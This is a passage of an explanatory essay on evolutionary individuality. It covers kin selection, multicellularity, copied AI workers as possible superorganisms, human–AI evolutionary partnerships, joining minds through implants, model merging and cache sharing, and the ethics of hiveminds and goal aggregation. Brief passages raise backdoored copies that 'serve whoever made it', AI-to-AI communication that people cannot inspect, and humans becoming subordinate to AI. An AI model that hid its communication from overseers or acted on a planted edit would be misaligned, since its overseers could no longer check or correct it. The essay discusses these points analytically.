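Suppose that a helper has one fewer offspring and the recipient has 1.2 more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so rB is 0.6, which is less than 1, and selection doesn't favour helping. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so rB is 1.2 and selection favours helping. With these numbers, selection favours helping only when relatedness is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

A termite worker is not a copy of its siblings, but it can still pass on more of its genes by helping its parents than by breeding, provided the young it helps to raise are full siblings. It is related by 0.5 to both its own offspring and its full siblings, so if it gives up one offspring to help its parents raise 1.2 more full siblings, it exchanges 0.5 for 0.6. Helping a sister raise 1.2 more young would give it only 0.3, because nieces and nephews are related to it by 0.25. Half-siblings are also related to it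 by 0.25, so if its mother has a new mate each time, the worker would do better to leave home and breed. West and colleagues report that obligate insect societies have arisen only where females mated for life with one male or reproduced without sex. Some queens now mate with many males, but they descend from queens that did not.

West and colleagues conclude that a large benefit from cooperation cannot make up for low relatedness in a major transition, because plenty of conflict can remain even when Hamilton's rule is satisfied. For example, siblings with a relatedness of 0.5 would help each other if the benefit (B) were 3 and the cost were 1, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. But each would still do better if the other did the helping.

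### Selection within groups and between them

In a simple example, twenty cells form two groups of ten. Group A has eight helpers and two free-riders, and group B has two helpers and eight free-riders. Every cell leaves one offspring plus five times the share of helpers in its group, but helping reduces a cell's own offspring by one. In group A, each free-rider leaves 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 offspring and each helper leaves 4. In group B, each free-rider leaves 2 and each helper leaves 1.

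Free-riders have more offspring than helpers in both groups, so the share of helpers falls from 80 to 76 per cent in group A and from 20 to 11 per cent in group B. But group A has 42 offspring and group B only 18, so in the whole population helpers go from 10 out of 20 to 34 out of 60, a rise from 50 to about 57 per cent.

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two effects:

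w̄Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(WΔP).

Here w̄ is the average number of offspring per cell, and Δp is the change in the share of helpers in the whole population. P is the share of helpers in a group, and W is the average number of offspring per cell in that group. The covariance Cov(W, P) measures how far groups with more helpers also have more offspring per cell. The last term is the average change in the share of helpers within groups, weighted by W.

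In the example, W is 4.2 in group A and 1.8 in group B, and the covariance is 0.36. The change inside the groups contributes −0.16, so the total is 0.20. Dividing by the average of 3 offspring gives a rise of 0.067, or about 7 percentage points. If the benefit were 2.5 instead of 5, the covariance would be 0.135 and free-riders would gain overall. Even with a benefit of 5, helpers would eventually lose if the two groups never mixed or split, because free-riders would keep gaining inside each group.

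Hamilton's rule gives the same results. Relatedness within these groups is the variance of P between groups, 0.09, divided by p(1 − p), or 0.25, which gives 0.36. Multiplying this by a benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1, but multiplying it by a benefit of 2.5 gives only 0.9. Biologists who talk about relatives and those who talk about groups are often describing the same process.

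### How bodies and colonies limit conflict

Now suppose that each group starts from a single cell. Half the groups consist entirely of helpers and half entirely of free-riders, so free-riders have no helpers to exploit. Helpers leave five offspring each and free-riders one, so helpers rise from 50 to 83 per cent of the population in one generation. An animal that begins as a fertilised egg passes through this kind of single-cell bottleneck.

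Policing can also limit conflict. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and a worker is more closely related to her own sons (0.5) than to her brothers (0.25). But because the queen has mated with many males, most of the other workers are the worker's half-sisters, and she is related to their sons by only 0.125. Selection therefore favours workers that destroy each other's eggs, and they do this so efficiently that workers gain little by laying. West and colleagues nevertheless think that policing has had a limited role in transitions within a species. Each increase in policing tends to bring a smaller benefit than the one before, so complete control will often not evolve.

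Division of labour removes some opportunities for conflict. In some colonies of green algae, large cells reproduce while small cells beat their whip-like tails to keep the colony afloat. The small cells have no descendants in the next colony, so their genes can get there only through the large ones. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) rates collectives by how narrow the bottleneck between generations is, how far reproduction is restricted to specialised parts, and how integrated the whole is. A human being scores high on all three, a buffalo herd scores low, and sponges fall somewhere in between.

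Cancer occurs when these controls fail. A cell acquires mutations that let it keep dividing when it should stop, and its descendants compete with one another and with healthy cells. In terms of Price's equation, selection within the group now works strongly against the group. Starting from one cell cannot prevent this, because cheating mutants can arise even among genetically identical cells, as Inglis, Ryu and colleagues note in *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?*. But this single-cell bottleneck does mean that most cancers die with the body they grew in.

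In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, the cells of a few cancers pass from one animal to another and have been evolving as separate lineages for many generations. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey discusses them in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) as cases where part of an individual gave rise to a new population on which selection acts. He also describes microbial experiments in which mutants that had exploited a simple group became the cells from which new groups grew, rather like eggs.

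### Evidence from 168 species

If conflict between cells prevents them from becoming a body, transitions should be more common in clonal groups, where all the cells descend from one. In *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) tested this on 168 species from nearly every multicellular lineage. In 149 of them, groups form when daughter cells stay with their parents, which makes the groups clonal. In the other 19, separate cells come together and may be unrelated. Fisher and colleagues then asked which species were obligately multicellular, meaning that they can complete their life cycle only as a group.

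Nine of the twelve lineages with clonal groups had made that transition, compared with none of the five lineages whose cells come together to form groups. If the nine transitions were distributed at random among all seventeen lineages, the chance that none would occur in those five is about 1 in 110. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups contained roughly a hundred times as many cells, but the number varied so much between lineages that this difference could be due to chance.

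Five lineages is a small sample, and clonal groups may differ from the others in more than relatedness. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, argue that the environment should also be considered, because cells may tend to come together on land and stay together in water. Relatedness can also be as high as 0.98 in groups that come together. Perhaps even a little conflict is enough to prevent the transition, or perhaps starting from one cell helps for another reason: cells with a shared developmental history may be easier to coordinate. Fisher and colleagues regard coordination as part of the mechanism, not as a rival explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of relatedness.

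Groups can both gain and lose by admitting outsiders. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, Driscoll and Travisano (2017) report an experiment in which yeast evolved clonal clusters, which then assembled into larger social groups. The larger groups outperformed solitary clusters, but they also let fast-growing single cells benefit without contributing.

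### Whether copied minds meet the conditions

The firm's thousand engineers begin with the same memories as well as the same design, an advantage that no group of cells has. Shulman's argument for superorganisms starts from this similarity. A willingness to give up one future copy of oneself for 1.2 copies of a colleague could spread among the engineers.

Relatedness, however, depends on how similar individuals are relative to the population they compete in. If every firm in the industry employs copies of the same engineer, each copy resembles her rivals as closely as she resembles her colleagues, so there are no differences for selection to act on. Selection then depends on whether her colleagues share any differences that arise later.

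The cells of a body become very different too, but the next body starts again from an egg, so a liver cell doesn't pass on its differences. If the firm copies its most experienced engineers, however, the copies inherit whatever distinguishes those engineers, including what they have learned and any trait that makes them more likely to be copied. Suppose one engineer in a thousand changes in a way that gets her twice as many copies as each of the others. After ten rounds of copying, there are 1,024 of her descendants for every 999 of the rest.

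Going back to last January's file would prevent this, but the firm would lose a year's learning. It could instead choose one experienced engineer and make all of next year's team from her. The new team would be uniform again, but the engineers in the old one would have spent the year competing to be chosen, rather like the bees that compete to become queens.

An owner could police copies more thoroughly than bees police eggs. Comparing files would reveal every copy that had changed, and the owner could delete or restore it. West and colleagues' doubt about whether complete policing can evolve matters less if someone can install it. But copies change whenever they learn, so the owner would still have to judge which changes were dangerous. Comparison also wouldn't detect an edit made to the saved file before it was copied. The thousand engineers would all share that edit, which might make them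 serve whoever made it.

Editing could also break up the unit by letting skills spread separately from the engineers who have them. If the firm can take a skill from one engineer and add it to another, skills can pass between minds much as some genes pass between bacteria. A module that is especially likely to be adopted could spread even if the engineers who carry it do slightly worse. This resembles conflict between genes more than conflict between cells, and starting the year with identical copies would not prevent it.

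Copied minds most clearly fail the condition of dependence. A firm can copy any one of its engineers without the other 999, so even a perfectly loyal team has taken only the first step. Specialisation might change this. West and colleagues explain that division of labour is beneficial when doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. Engineers edited for a single task might become useless apart from their team. But while insects that have lost an ability may take a very long time to regain it, a firm with a backup of the original engineer could quickly undo the specialisation. The transition would probably last only if nobody kept the backup or had permission to use it.

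### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Whether unrelated partners come into conflict seems to depend on how they reach the next generation. A mitochondrion gets into new hosts only if its host reproduces, so their interests largely coincide. The bacteria in bean roots, by contrast, can move between plants, and the plants give more resources to the bacteria that cooperate better.

Rainey has proposed that humans and AI could become partners of the first type. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he imagines that everyone has an AI device and that parents' devices pass their algorithms to their children's devices. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, selection could act on the combinations, even if no AI could copy itself unaided.

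Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg made a different case in 2025. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, quotes them considering an AI that is spread across the world's institutions and does not replicate, but learns from people and shapes them in turn. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes the resulting division of labour, in which humans would provide reproduction and energy and AI would be the informational hub. It lists early signs of this, including AI's influence on the choice of partners and careers, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

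Those signs are evidence of dependence, which is different from inheritance. People in cities depend on power stations without forming a new organism with them. Rainey's 2026 paper largely accepts this point. He writes that an AI that persists without reproducing can change which humans have children, but unless the combination of humans and AI itself reproduces, it remains largely outside full evolutionary individuality. A single worldwide AI would also have no rivals, so selection could not favour one AI over another.

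The 2026 paper therefore gives more weight to two other possibilities. AI systems might reproduce and evolve on their own and then form partnerships with humans, as microbes once did with each other, or AI might become part of what children inherit. Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces the new component itself. In a preprint of the paper, he called this "synthetic endosymbiosis" and compared it with language, which every child acquires but which has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers.

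Inherited AI would be hard to keep intact for a human generation. If updates each year overwrite a tenth of what remains from the parents' devices, only about 7 per cent is left after 25 years. A child also has two parents, whose systems may be incompatible, and can switch to a friend's system. This makes AI more like soil bacteria than like mitochondria. Institutions could require transmission from parent to child, as Rainey would reply, but it is hard to see why they would forbid people to replace an old system with a better one.

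Businesses may be a more plausible case. Firms compete, but they do not usually have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge were held in an AI system that could be copied elsewhere and recruit new staff. Schönfeldt also considers organisations, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, because he finds it unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages would come under the right kind of selection. Copying could take months, which avoids the problem of long human generations. But the new firm's staff would not be the offspring of the old firm's staff, and they could have children without the firm, so it might be more accurate to say that the AI reproduces and the humans are part of its environment.

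Rainey warns that making the AI would not necessarily put humans in charge of a combined individual. The archaeon's descendants became the cell's controlling centre, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Humans could become essential but subordinate, as the mitochondrion did. The preprint did not include this warning, and neither version claims that the transition will happen. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the paper sets out conditions and makes no prediction.

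Even if a human–AI combination reproduced as a whole, it might not have one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts that the evolutionary proposal raises a useful question, but asks how else the combination would have to be organised to be a cognitive individual. An oak reproduces as a whole and presumably has no mind. Conversely, the thousand engineers could share every thought and still be a thousand files that anyone with access could copy separately.

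## How minds could be joined

For the thousand engineers to share every thought, the firm would have to connect their minds, and the result would depend on which parts it connected. Suppose it starts with two engineers, one who designs bridges and one who writes accounting software.

The loosest connection between two engineers' minds lets them exchange messages faster. Like email, it carries information from one engineer's output to the other's senses, without connecting to anything inside either mind. The sender still has to choose what to put into words, and the receiver may misread the message or not believe it.

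To share memories, the firm has to connect the stores that hold each engineer's experiences, and the cues that call up memories have to work across both stores. Copying the records isn't enough, because the bridge designer's memory of a cracked girder is useful to her colleague only if something in the colleague's own work can bring it to mind.

Skills are harder to share than memories. Someone who received a colleague's memories of piano lessons still couldn't play the piano. The ability depends on the strengths of many connections, which are also used for other things, and sharing it would mean transferring those strengths in a form that fits the receiver's existing habits. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether knowledge could be moved from one mind to another without also transferring the values of the person it came from.

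Shared attention needs a live two-way connection between the processes that determine what each mind is thinking about. If one engineer notices that a total looks wrong, the other must be able to start thinking about it without being told. Complete fusion also connects goals and decisions, so neither engineer could want or do anything that the other did not. Real designs might not follow this order. The design that Sotala and Valpola prefer shares all memories but keeps several streams of attention.

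### An artificial extension of the cortex

Sotala and Valpola first consider connecting two brains directly, much as the corpus callosum connects the two halves of one brain. They reason that if cutting the corpus callosum turns one conscious mind into two, connecting two brains should turn two conscious minds into one. They call this a reverse split-brain operation. The joined mind would have both people's knowledge. If surgeons later broke the connection, each person would keep only those memories of the joined period that their own brain had stored. The argument relies on the traditional view that split-brain patients have two conscious minds, which later experiments have weakened. Joining would also have a drawback, since two people sharing one focus of attention could think about only one thing at a time.

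They therefore propose an exocortex, an artificial device that would work with the brain as smoothly as the brain's parts work with each other. The proposal relies on three properties of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

The cortex processes all kinds of information in much the same way. When surgeons rerouted fibres from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area developed representations of what the animals saw. Adults can learn to see, to a limited extent, with a device that turns images into patterns of touch on the tongue. If the cortex uses a single method for everything, engineers need to copy only that method.

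Another hypothesis is that attention comes from competition between interpretations. Each area of cortex favours some interpretation of its own input, but signals from neighbouring areas can change which one it favours. An interpretation with enough support spreads until most of the cortex represents the same object, and the person becomes conscious of it. An exocortex could take part if it followed the same rule and had enough connections to the brain for each to change which interpretation the other favours.

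Finally, the cortex moves information between areas. Long-term memories first form in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and gradually settle in the cortex. Some mammals sleep one hemisphere at a time, and the hemisphere that slept acquires a memory of what happened in the meantime only after both have been awake together. The brain might therefore fill an exocortex with memories without anyone decoding them.

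A brain and its exocortex, the device connected to it, would need at least days, and more likely months or years, to adapt to each other's signals. Two people with exocortices could then connect them through a standard interface without another long adjustment. They might begin by exchanging tastes, images and memories. As a brain aged, its exocortex would take over more of its work, until most of the mind ran in the device. An exocortex could keep several sets of activity from interfering with one another, which a brain can't do, so several streams of attention could use and update one store of memories. Sotala and Valpola suggest that after enough trade and theft of memories, some minds might differ only in their ultimate goals. Emulated minds could be joined without an exocortex, because linking a neuron in one emulated brain to a neuron in another might be no different from linking two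 neurons in the same brain.

The standard interface is the weakest step. Even if all cortex learns in the same way, two adults' brains have not learned the same code. The hemispheres of one brain develop together, as did the brains of the linked twins. Sotala and Valpola concede that the adult cortex has lost much of its ability to adapt, and suggest adding fresh areas to the exocortex to compensate.

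Brain implants in 2012 also had far fewer connections than joining two minds would probably need. The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola thought that joining two minds would take a number of connections of a similar order of magnitude, probably at least millions. An implant they cited in 2012 had 96 electrodes and let a paralysed person control a robotic hand. They put the gap at several orders of magnitude but considered closing it merely a matter of scaling up.

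Progress since then has been modest by that standard. The implant made by the company Neuralink, which a person first received in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. In 2025, a team led from Columbia University described a chip with 65,536 electrodes, though it can record from only 1,024 at a time. If a million connections were enough, the implants used in people would now have about a thousandth of the number needed, up from about a ten-thousandth. If it takes as many as the corpus callosum has, they are still short by a factor of about 200,000. The implants that let people control computers also mainly record brain activity, whereas joining two minds would require writing to the brain as precisely as reading from it.

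Experiments that link people's brains have carried very little information. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, describes one in which electrodes on the sender's scalp picked up a signal and magnetic stimulation made the receiver see flashes of light. He notes that such links usually work in one direction. In *BrainNet* (2019), two people helped a third play a game like Tetris by sending only "rotate the block" or "don't". The groups made the right choice 81 per cent of the time on average. In both experiments, the link carried messages more slowly than speech does.

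### Combining the weights of artificial networks

Artificial networks need no surgery, because anyone who has the files can read and change every number in them. The simplest way to combine two is to average their weights. In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues trained one network further in several different ways and averaged the results. The average was often more accurate than the best single version. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023) that one can also add skills together:

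w = w₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂).

Here w₀ stands for the original weights, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from training for each skill, and λ sets how strongly to apply those changes. Takuya Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used a program to search for good combinations of a Japanese-language model and two models trained for mathematics. On a Japanese-language mathematics test, none of the three original models got more than 30 per cent of the answers right, but one merged model got 52 per cent.

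All three originals descended from the same network, which is why averaging them made sense. Take a tiny network with two units that computes

f(x) = 3·max(0, x) + 5·max(0, −x).

Suppose one file lists the units' input weights as (1, −1) and their output weights as (3, 5). Another file lists the same units in the opposite order, as (−1, 1) and (5, 3). The two networks do the same thing, but their average has input weights of (0, 0), so it outputs 0 whatever x is. Reordering the units in one file before averaging would fix this, but networks that learned separately may not have matching units.

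Merging the weights of two networks can transfer skills, but it is closer to having a child than to joining minds, because it produces a third network while the originals can keep running unchanged without ever exchanging anything.

### Passing internal states between models

Language models that work together usually exchange text. Each token in a message, chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000, can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) contrasts this with the network's internal state when it chose the token, which takes up more than 40,000 bits. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because a message can contain many tokens and much of the internal state may not matter to the task. Even so, a token doesn't show which other words were nearly as probable. Liu still recommends text where people need to check the messages.

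Engineers can pass one agent's cache, the numbers its network stores for each token, to another agent. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) claims that this transfers working memory without loss. Copies of one model can read each other's caches directly, but different models need a translator.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to convert one model's cache for use by another. Even two models from the same family had very different caches before conversion. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, small models that received a converted cache scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than models that received a written analysis, and on average they answered 2.5 times as fast. The converted cache worked only when added to the receiver's own cache. When it replaced that cache, the average score was 21 per cent, worse than guessing among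 four answers.

The receivers in those tests could also read the question. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, in which only the sender saw it. The translator first learned to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have formed by reading the question itself. Across six pairings of models, receivers solved 82 to 91 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 19 to 57 per cent when they had only a written message. In another test, two agents each read different documents, and a third had to combine what they had read. It answered 56 per cent of questions exactly right from the two agents' caches, and 24 per cent when it received the documents as text. The researchers had trained the translator for this task, which may account for part of the advantage. Each pair of models also needs its own translator in each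 direction, so ten models would need 90. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats what the models should send as an open question, partly because newer models keep other kinds of internal state as well.

A receiver's score may improve even if it uses nothing the sender knew. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested for this by giving receivers the cache from a different problem. When only the sender had seen some made-up facts, the right cache let the receiver answer all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs, while a cache with irrelevant facts left it at about 25 per cent. Copies of a model can therefore pass on private information. But on ordinary school mathematics, which the receiver could do alone, one model scored 93.7 per cent with either cache. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered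 the score by 14.7 points and swapping it lowered the score by only 0.4, so having some well-formed cache mattered far more than having the right one. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the translator released by Fu and colleagues conveyed private facts.

In all these systems the sender hands over its cache and has no further part in the answer. *Hogwild! Inference* (2025), by Gleb Rodionov and colleagues, comes closer to a joint mind. They ran several copies of one model on a shared cache, so each could use what the others were writing as they wrote it. This resembles Sotala and Valpola's design of one memory with several streams of attention. But each copy still chose its own next word, and the sharing ended with the task. Nobody has shown that such copies come to share a focus of attention or merge goals of their own, and it is unclear whether they have experiences that could merge.

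### Similar answers without a connection

Models can also sound like one mind without being connected. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Across a hundred open-ended requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, on a scale that compares the meanings of texts.

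Despite the paper's title, these models are not a hive mind in the sense used here, because a change in one doesn't directly affect the others, as it can in joined minds. If someone edited one model to call time a thief, the other 24 would still write about rivers. Their answers are probably similar because the models were trained on similar data with similar methods, just as pupils with the same textbook make the same mistakes. Joined minds can be quite different from each other, as the economist and the physicist would be. Two models that give similar answers may still be hard to join, since they may have reached those answers through incompatible internal states.

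### Whether two subjects can become one

Even a perfect connection between two brains might leave two subjects who influenced each other very closely. William James argued in 1890 that a hundred feelings, however tightly packed together, would each remain "shut in its own skin". If a feeling belonging to the whole group then appeared, it would be a new fact that the hundred feelings did not explain.

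The philosopher Luke Roelofs (2019) argues in *Combining Minds* that subjects can combine. If someone touches your hand, they touch you with that same touch. Roelofs thinks a whole can similarly have an experience because one of its parts has it. Suppose Ann tastes coffee while Ben hears a train. On this view, the pair has both experiences, and a suitable connection between the two brains could make them one joint experience. Ann and Ben could remain subjects within the larger subject.

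The difficulty is that a point of view seems to exclude things as well as include them. Ann tastes her coffee in silence. If her point of view survives inside the pair, the pair seems to taste coffee in silence and also to taste it while hearing a train. The philosopher Sam Coleman has pressed such an objection. Roelofs's defenders can answer that silence is only an absence of sound in Ann's experience, and a whole can have what one of its parts lacks. That removes the contradiction, but James's worry remains. A full description of what Ann and Ben feel, and of every link between their brains, apparently wouldn't imply that anyone experiences the taste and the sound together. But nobody can explain why the links within a single brain produce a joint experience either.

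### Whether joining would be desirable

Danaher and Petersen define a hivemind in the narrow sense as a collective whose members can no longer be recovered as separate agents and no longer have moral value of their own. Between this and an ordinary society, collectives can have varying degrees of rational unity (shared beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation) and phenomenological unity (shared experience). A well-run company has a good deal of rational unity and perhaps no phenomenological unity.

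They begin with an argument for "axiological openness", meaning openness about what is valuable:

1. If moral norms vary greatly between periods and cultures, we should be open to the possibility that ours are wrong, and willing to consider or try others.
2. Moral norms do vary in this way.
3. The priority that Western liberal societies give to the individual is one such norm.
4. Therefore we should be open to alternatives to individualism, including a hivemind society.

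The philosopher Tim Christie thinks the morality of such a society would be too different from ours to imagine. Danaher and Petersen reply that people could move towards it gradually, guided at each step by values they already held. They add that individualism is fairly recent and local, and that many Buddhists deny there is a self. But variation between societies is, on its own, weak evidence against a norm. Many societies have accepted slavery, and that is no reason to be open to it now. Danaher and Petersen themselves treat this argument from variation as preliminary.

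Danaher and Petersen argue mainly that a hivemind would provide things people already value. It could remove the mental barriers that limit intimacy even between lovers. It could solve problems that no individual understands in full, as large research teams already do. People who stopped seeing themselves as separate might become more impartial and find meaning in belonging to something larger that could outlive any human body. Danaher and Petersen admit that joining would involve losses, though any way of life does too.

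Danaher and Petersen answer three objections to hiveminds. The first, from Christie and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, is that individualism has practical and biological roots, since a person with one body has to settle on one plan of action. Danaher and Petersen reply that both accept that technology could change this. The second is that regimes which subordinated individuals to the group caused terrible suffering. They reply that those regimes had other aims and used force, which nobody should use to create a hivemind. The third is that nobody can validly consent to joining a hivemind, any more than to slavery. They argue that a slave is still a person who lacks freedom, whereas someone who dissolves into a hivemind no longer exists as a person who could lack it. They think euthanasia or suicide is a closer comparison, and advise trying milder forms of joining first.

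That comparison gives individualists a strong reply. If joining ends the person who joins, she never gets the intimacy or longer life that Danaher and Petersen describe, because those go to someone else. She might still choose it, as people sometimes die for a cause, but defenders of joining would then have to show that the hivemind was worth dying for. Some of the promised goods also seem to need separate people. Altruism is concern for others, and a mind that looks after its own parts is only being prudent. Problem-solving can also benefit from separateness. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If they share every thought, and so every mistake, their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. A trial would not settle the matter, since someone might come back enthusiastic because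 the connection had changed what she wanted.

Danaher and Petersen could appeal to Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. On that view, a person who merges with others keeps part of what matters in survival if the merged mind remembers her life and carries out some of her intentions. This is plausible if she merges with one other person, but much less so if her plans have to compete with those of a million others. Their case for partial connections is stronger, because these could offer some of the intimacy of a full merger and still leave someone who could ask to be disconnected.

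## When two agents can adopt one set of goals

Two agents could become one without sharing any thoughts or experience. Suppose Alice and Bob are digital minds, and each owns half the computers in a data centre. Together they write a new program, agree on its goals, hand their computers over to it and shut themselves down. They never connected their memories or attention, but a single agent now controls all the computers, so by the criterion of agency two minds have become one.

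If Alice wants to fill the data centre with music and Bob wants to fill it with mathematics, they have to decide what their successor should want.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955) answered a version of this question in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He wanted to know how a moral observer should rank policies that affect many people, and he used the result to defend utilitarianism. It applies equally to a successor that serves two members. Mongin (1994) states the theorem in one sentence. Spelled out, its assumptions are:

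- each member has a utility function and prefers plans with higher expected utility;
- so does the successor;
- all of them assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of each plan;
- if every member is indifferent between two plans, the successor is too.

It follows that the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions:

U = aU₁ + bU₂ + c.

The constant c does not affect any choice. If the successor must also prefer any plan that benefits one member without making the other worse off, the weights a and b are positive.

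To see why, we can plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two plans at the same point, so the successor must value those plans equally. A coin toss between two plans lies halfway between their points, and a successor that maximises expected utility must give it the average of their values. A function that behaves like this everywhere has a flat plane as its graph, and the formula above describes such a plane.

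The theorem can leave the successor with no reason to prefer a fair procedure. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a telescope that they can't share, and it is worth 1 to each. With equal weights, the successor values giving it to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin for it all at 1, so it has no reason to prefer the coin toss. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about designing an AI to serve all of humanity, argues against adding a term for equality, on the grounds that our intuitions about fairness concern the distribution of goods and may be a poor guide to the distribution of utility. That is a good answer when a second cake is worth less to someone than the first, because the utility functions already take this into account, but it doesn't give the successor a reason to toss a coin for the telescope.

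### What sets the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, and a weight is meaningful only once we fix the scale of the utility functions. If Alice multiplies all her utilities by 100, they still describe the same choices, but the successor has to divide her weight by 100 to keep acting as before.

Two agents who are negotiating need only agree on a deal, which then determines the weights on their utilities. They don't need a way to compare Alice's gains with Bob's, as a moral observer would. Suppose the best plans open to them are those for which the squares of their utilities add up to 100, and each would get 3.5 without a deal. Under John Nash's bargaining solution, they choose the plan that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Each then gets about 7.1, which corresponds to equal weights. Now suppose Bob can credibly threaten to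 sabotage Alice's computers, so that without a deal she would get 0 and he would still get 3.5. The solution then gives Alice 6 and Bob 8, with weights in the ratio 3 to 4. The successor will favour Bob for as long as it runs, even though he never has to carry out the threat.

### When the members disagree about the facts

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree about probabilities. Suppose they have one cake to allot tomorrow. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent and Bob thinks it is 10 per cent. Both value cake in proportion to the amount they get, and a whole cake is worth 1. An equal split is worth 0.5 to each. A deal that gives Alice the cake if it rains and Bob the cake if it doesn't is worth 0.9 to each, according to their own estimates of the chance of rain.

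A successor with fixed weights a for Alice and b for Bob, and a single probability q of rain, has trouble agreeing with them. It values their bet at qa + (1 − q)b. It values a split that gives Alice a share x at xa + (1 − x)b. The bet is better by

(q − x)(a − b).

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to every split that gives Alice between 0.1 and 0.9 of the cake. The successor can share all these preferences only if it favours Alice and thinks rain at least 90 per cent likely, or favours Bob and thinks rain at most 10 per cent likely. In either case, it would most like to give the whole cake to the person it favours, whatever the weather.

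Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved a more general result. They required a group to base its beliefs only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values, to accept any belief that all members share, and never to choose a plan when another would be better for everyone. Only dictatorial rules for combining beliefs meet these conditions, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, showed that the problem can arise for a single group, even without requiring a rule that works for all groups. If the members' beliefs and utilities are sufficiently independent of one another, respecting unanimity leads to some form of dictatorship, and the strongest version of the unanimity requirement may be impossible to meet.

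One response is to give unanimity less weight. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, that a shared preference has no authority if people hold it for conflicting reasons. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and they can't both be right. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that if the unanimity condition is suitably restricted, the group can average both its members' utilities and their beliefs. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's successor would then think rain 50 per cent likely and see no advantage in the bet.

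Averaging beliefs can also give different results depending on whether the agents average before or after seeing new evidence. If Alice thinks rain is 90 per cent likely and Bob now thinks it is 50 per cent likely, the average is 70 per cent. Dark clouds that multiply the odds of rain by four raise this to about 90 per cent. But if both see the clouds first and then average, the result is about 89 per cent. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that under mild conditions a group that updates consistently must combine beliefs geometrically. In this example, that means multiplying the two members' odds and taking the square root. Alice's odds are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 1, so the group's are 3 to 1. The clouds raise the group's odds to 12 to 1, whether the members combine their beliefs before or after seeing them.

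These proposals suit a government or an expert committee better than a merger. Mongin's argument concerns what an observer should choose for society, but Alice and Bob are deciding whether to merge at all. Each will judge the deal by his or her own beliefs, and by those beliefs a successor that refuses the bet offers much less than one that accepts it.

### A successor that settles bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the unanimity requirement and gives up fixed weights. He considers two agents who build a third, and calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. He proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, at every step, it picks the action that maximises

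w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the two members agreed on at the start, and o is everything the successor has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs assigned to those observations, given the successor's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility she would expect from the action under her updated beliefs. Bob's terms are defined in the same way.

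With equal starting weights, rain gives Alice's claim to the cake a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice gets the cake. On a dry day the weights are reversed, so Bob gets it. The bet remains the best policy as long as Alice's starting weight is between 0.1 and 0.9. If she and Bob had the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) would always be equal, and the weights would stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

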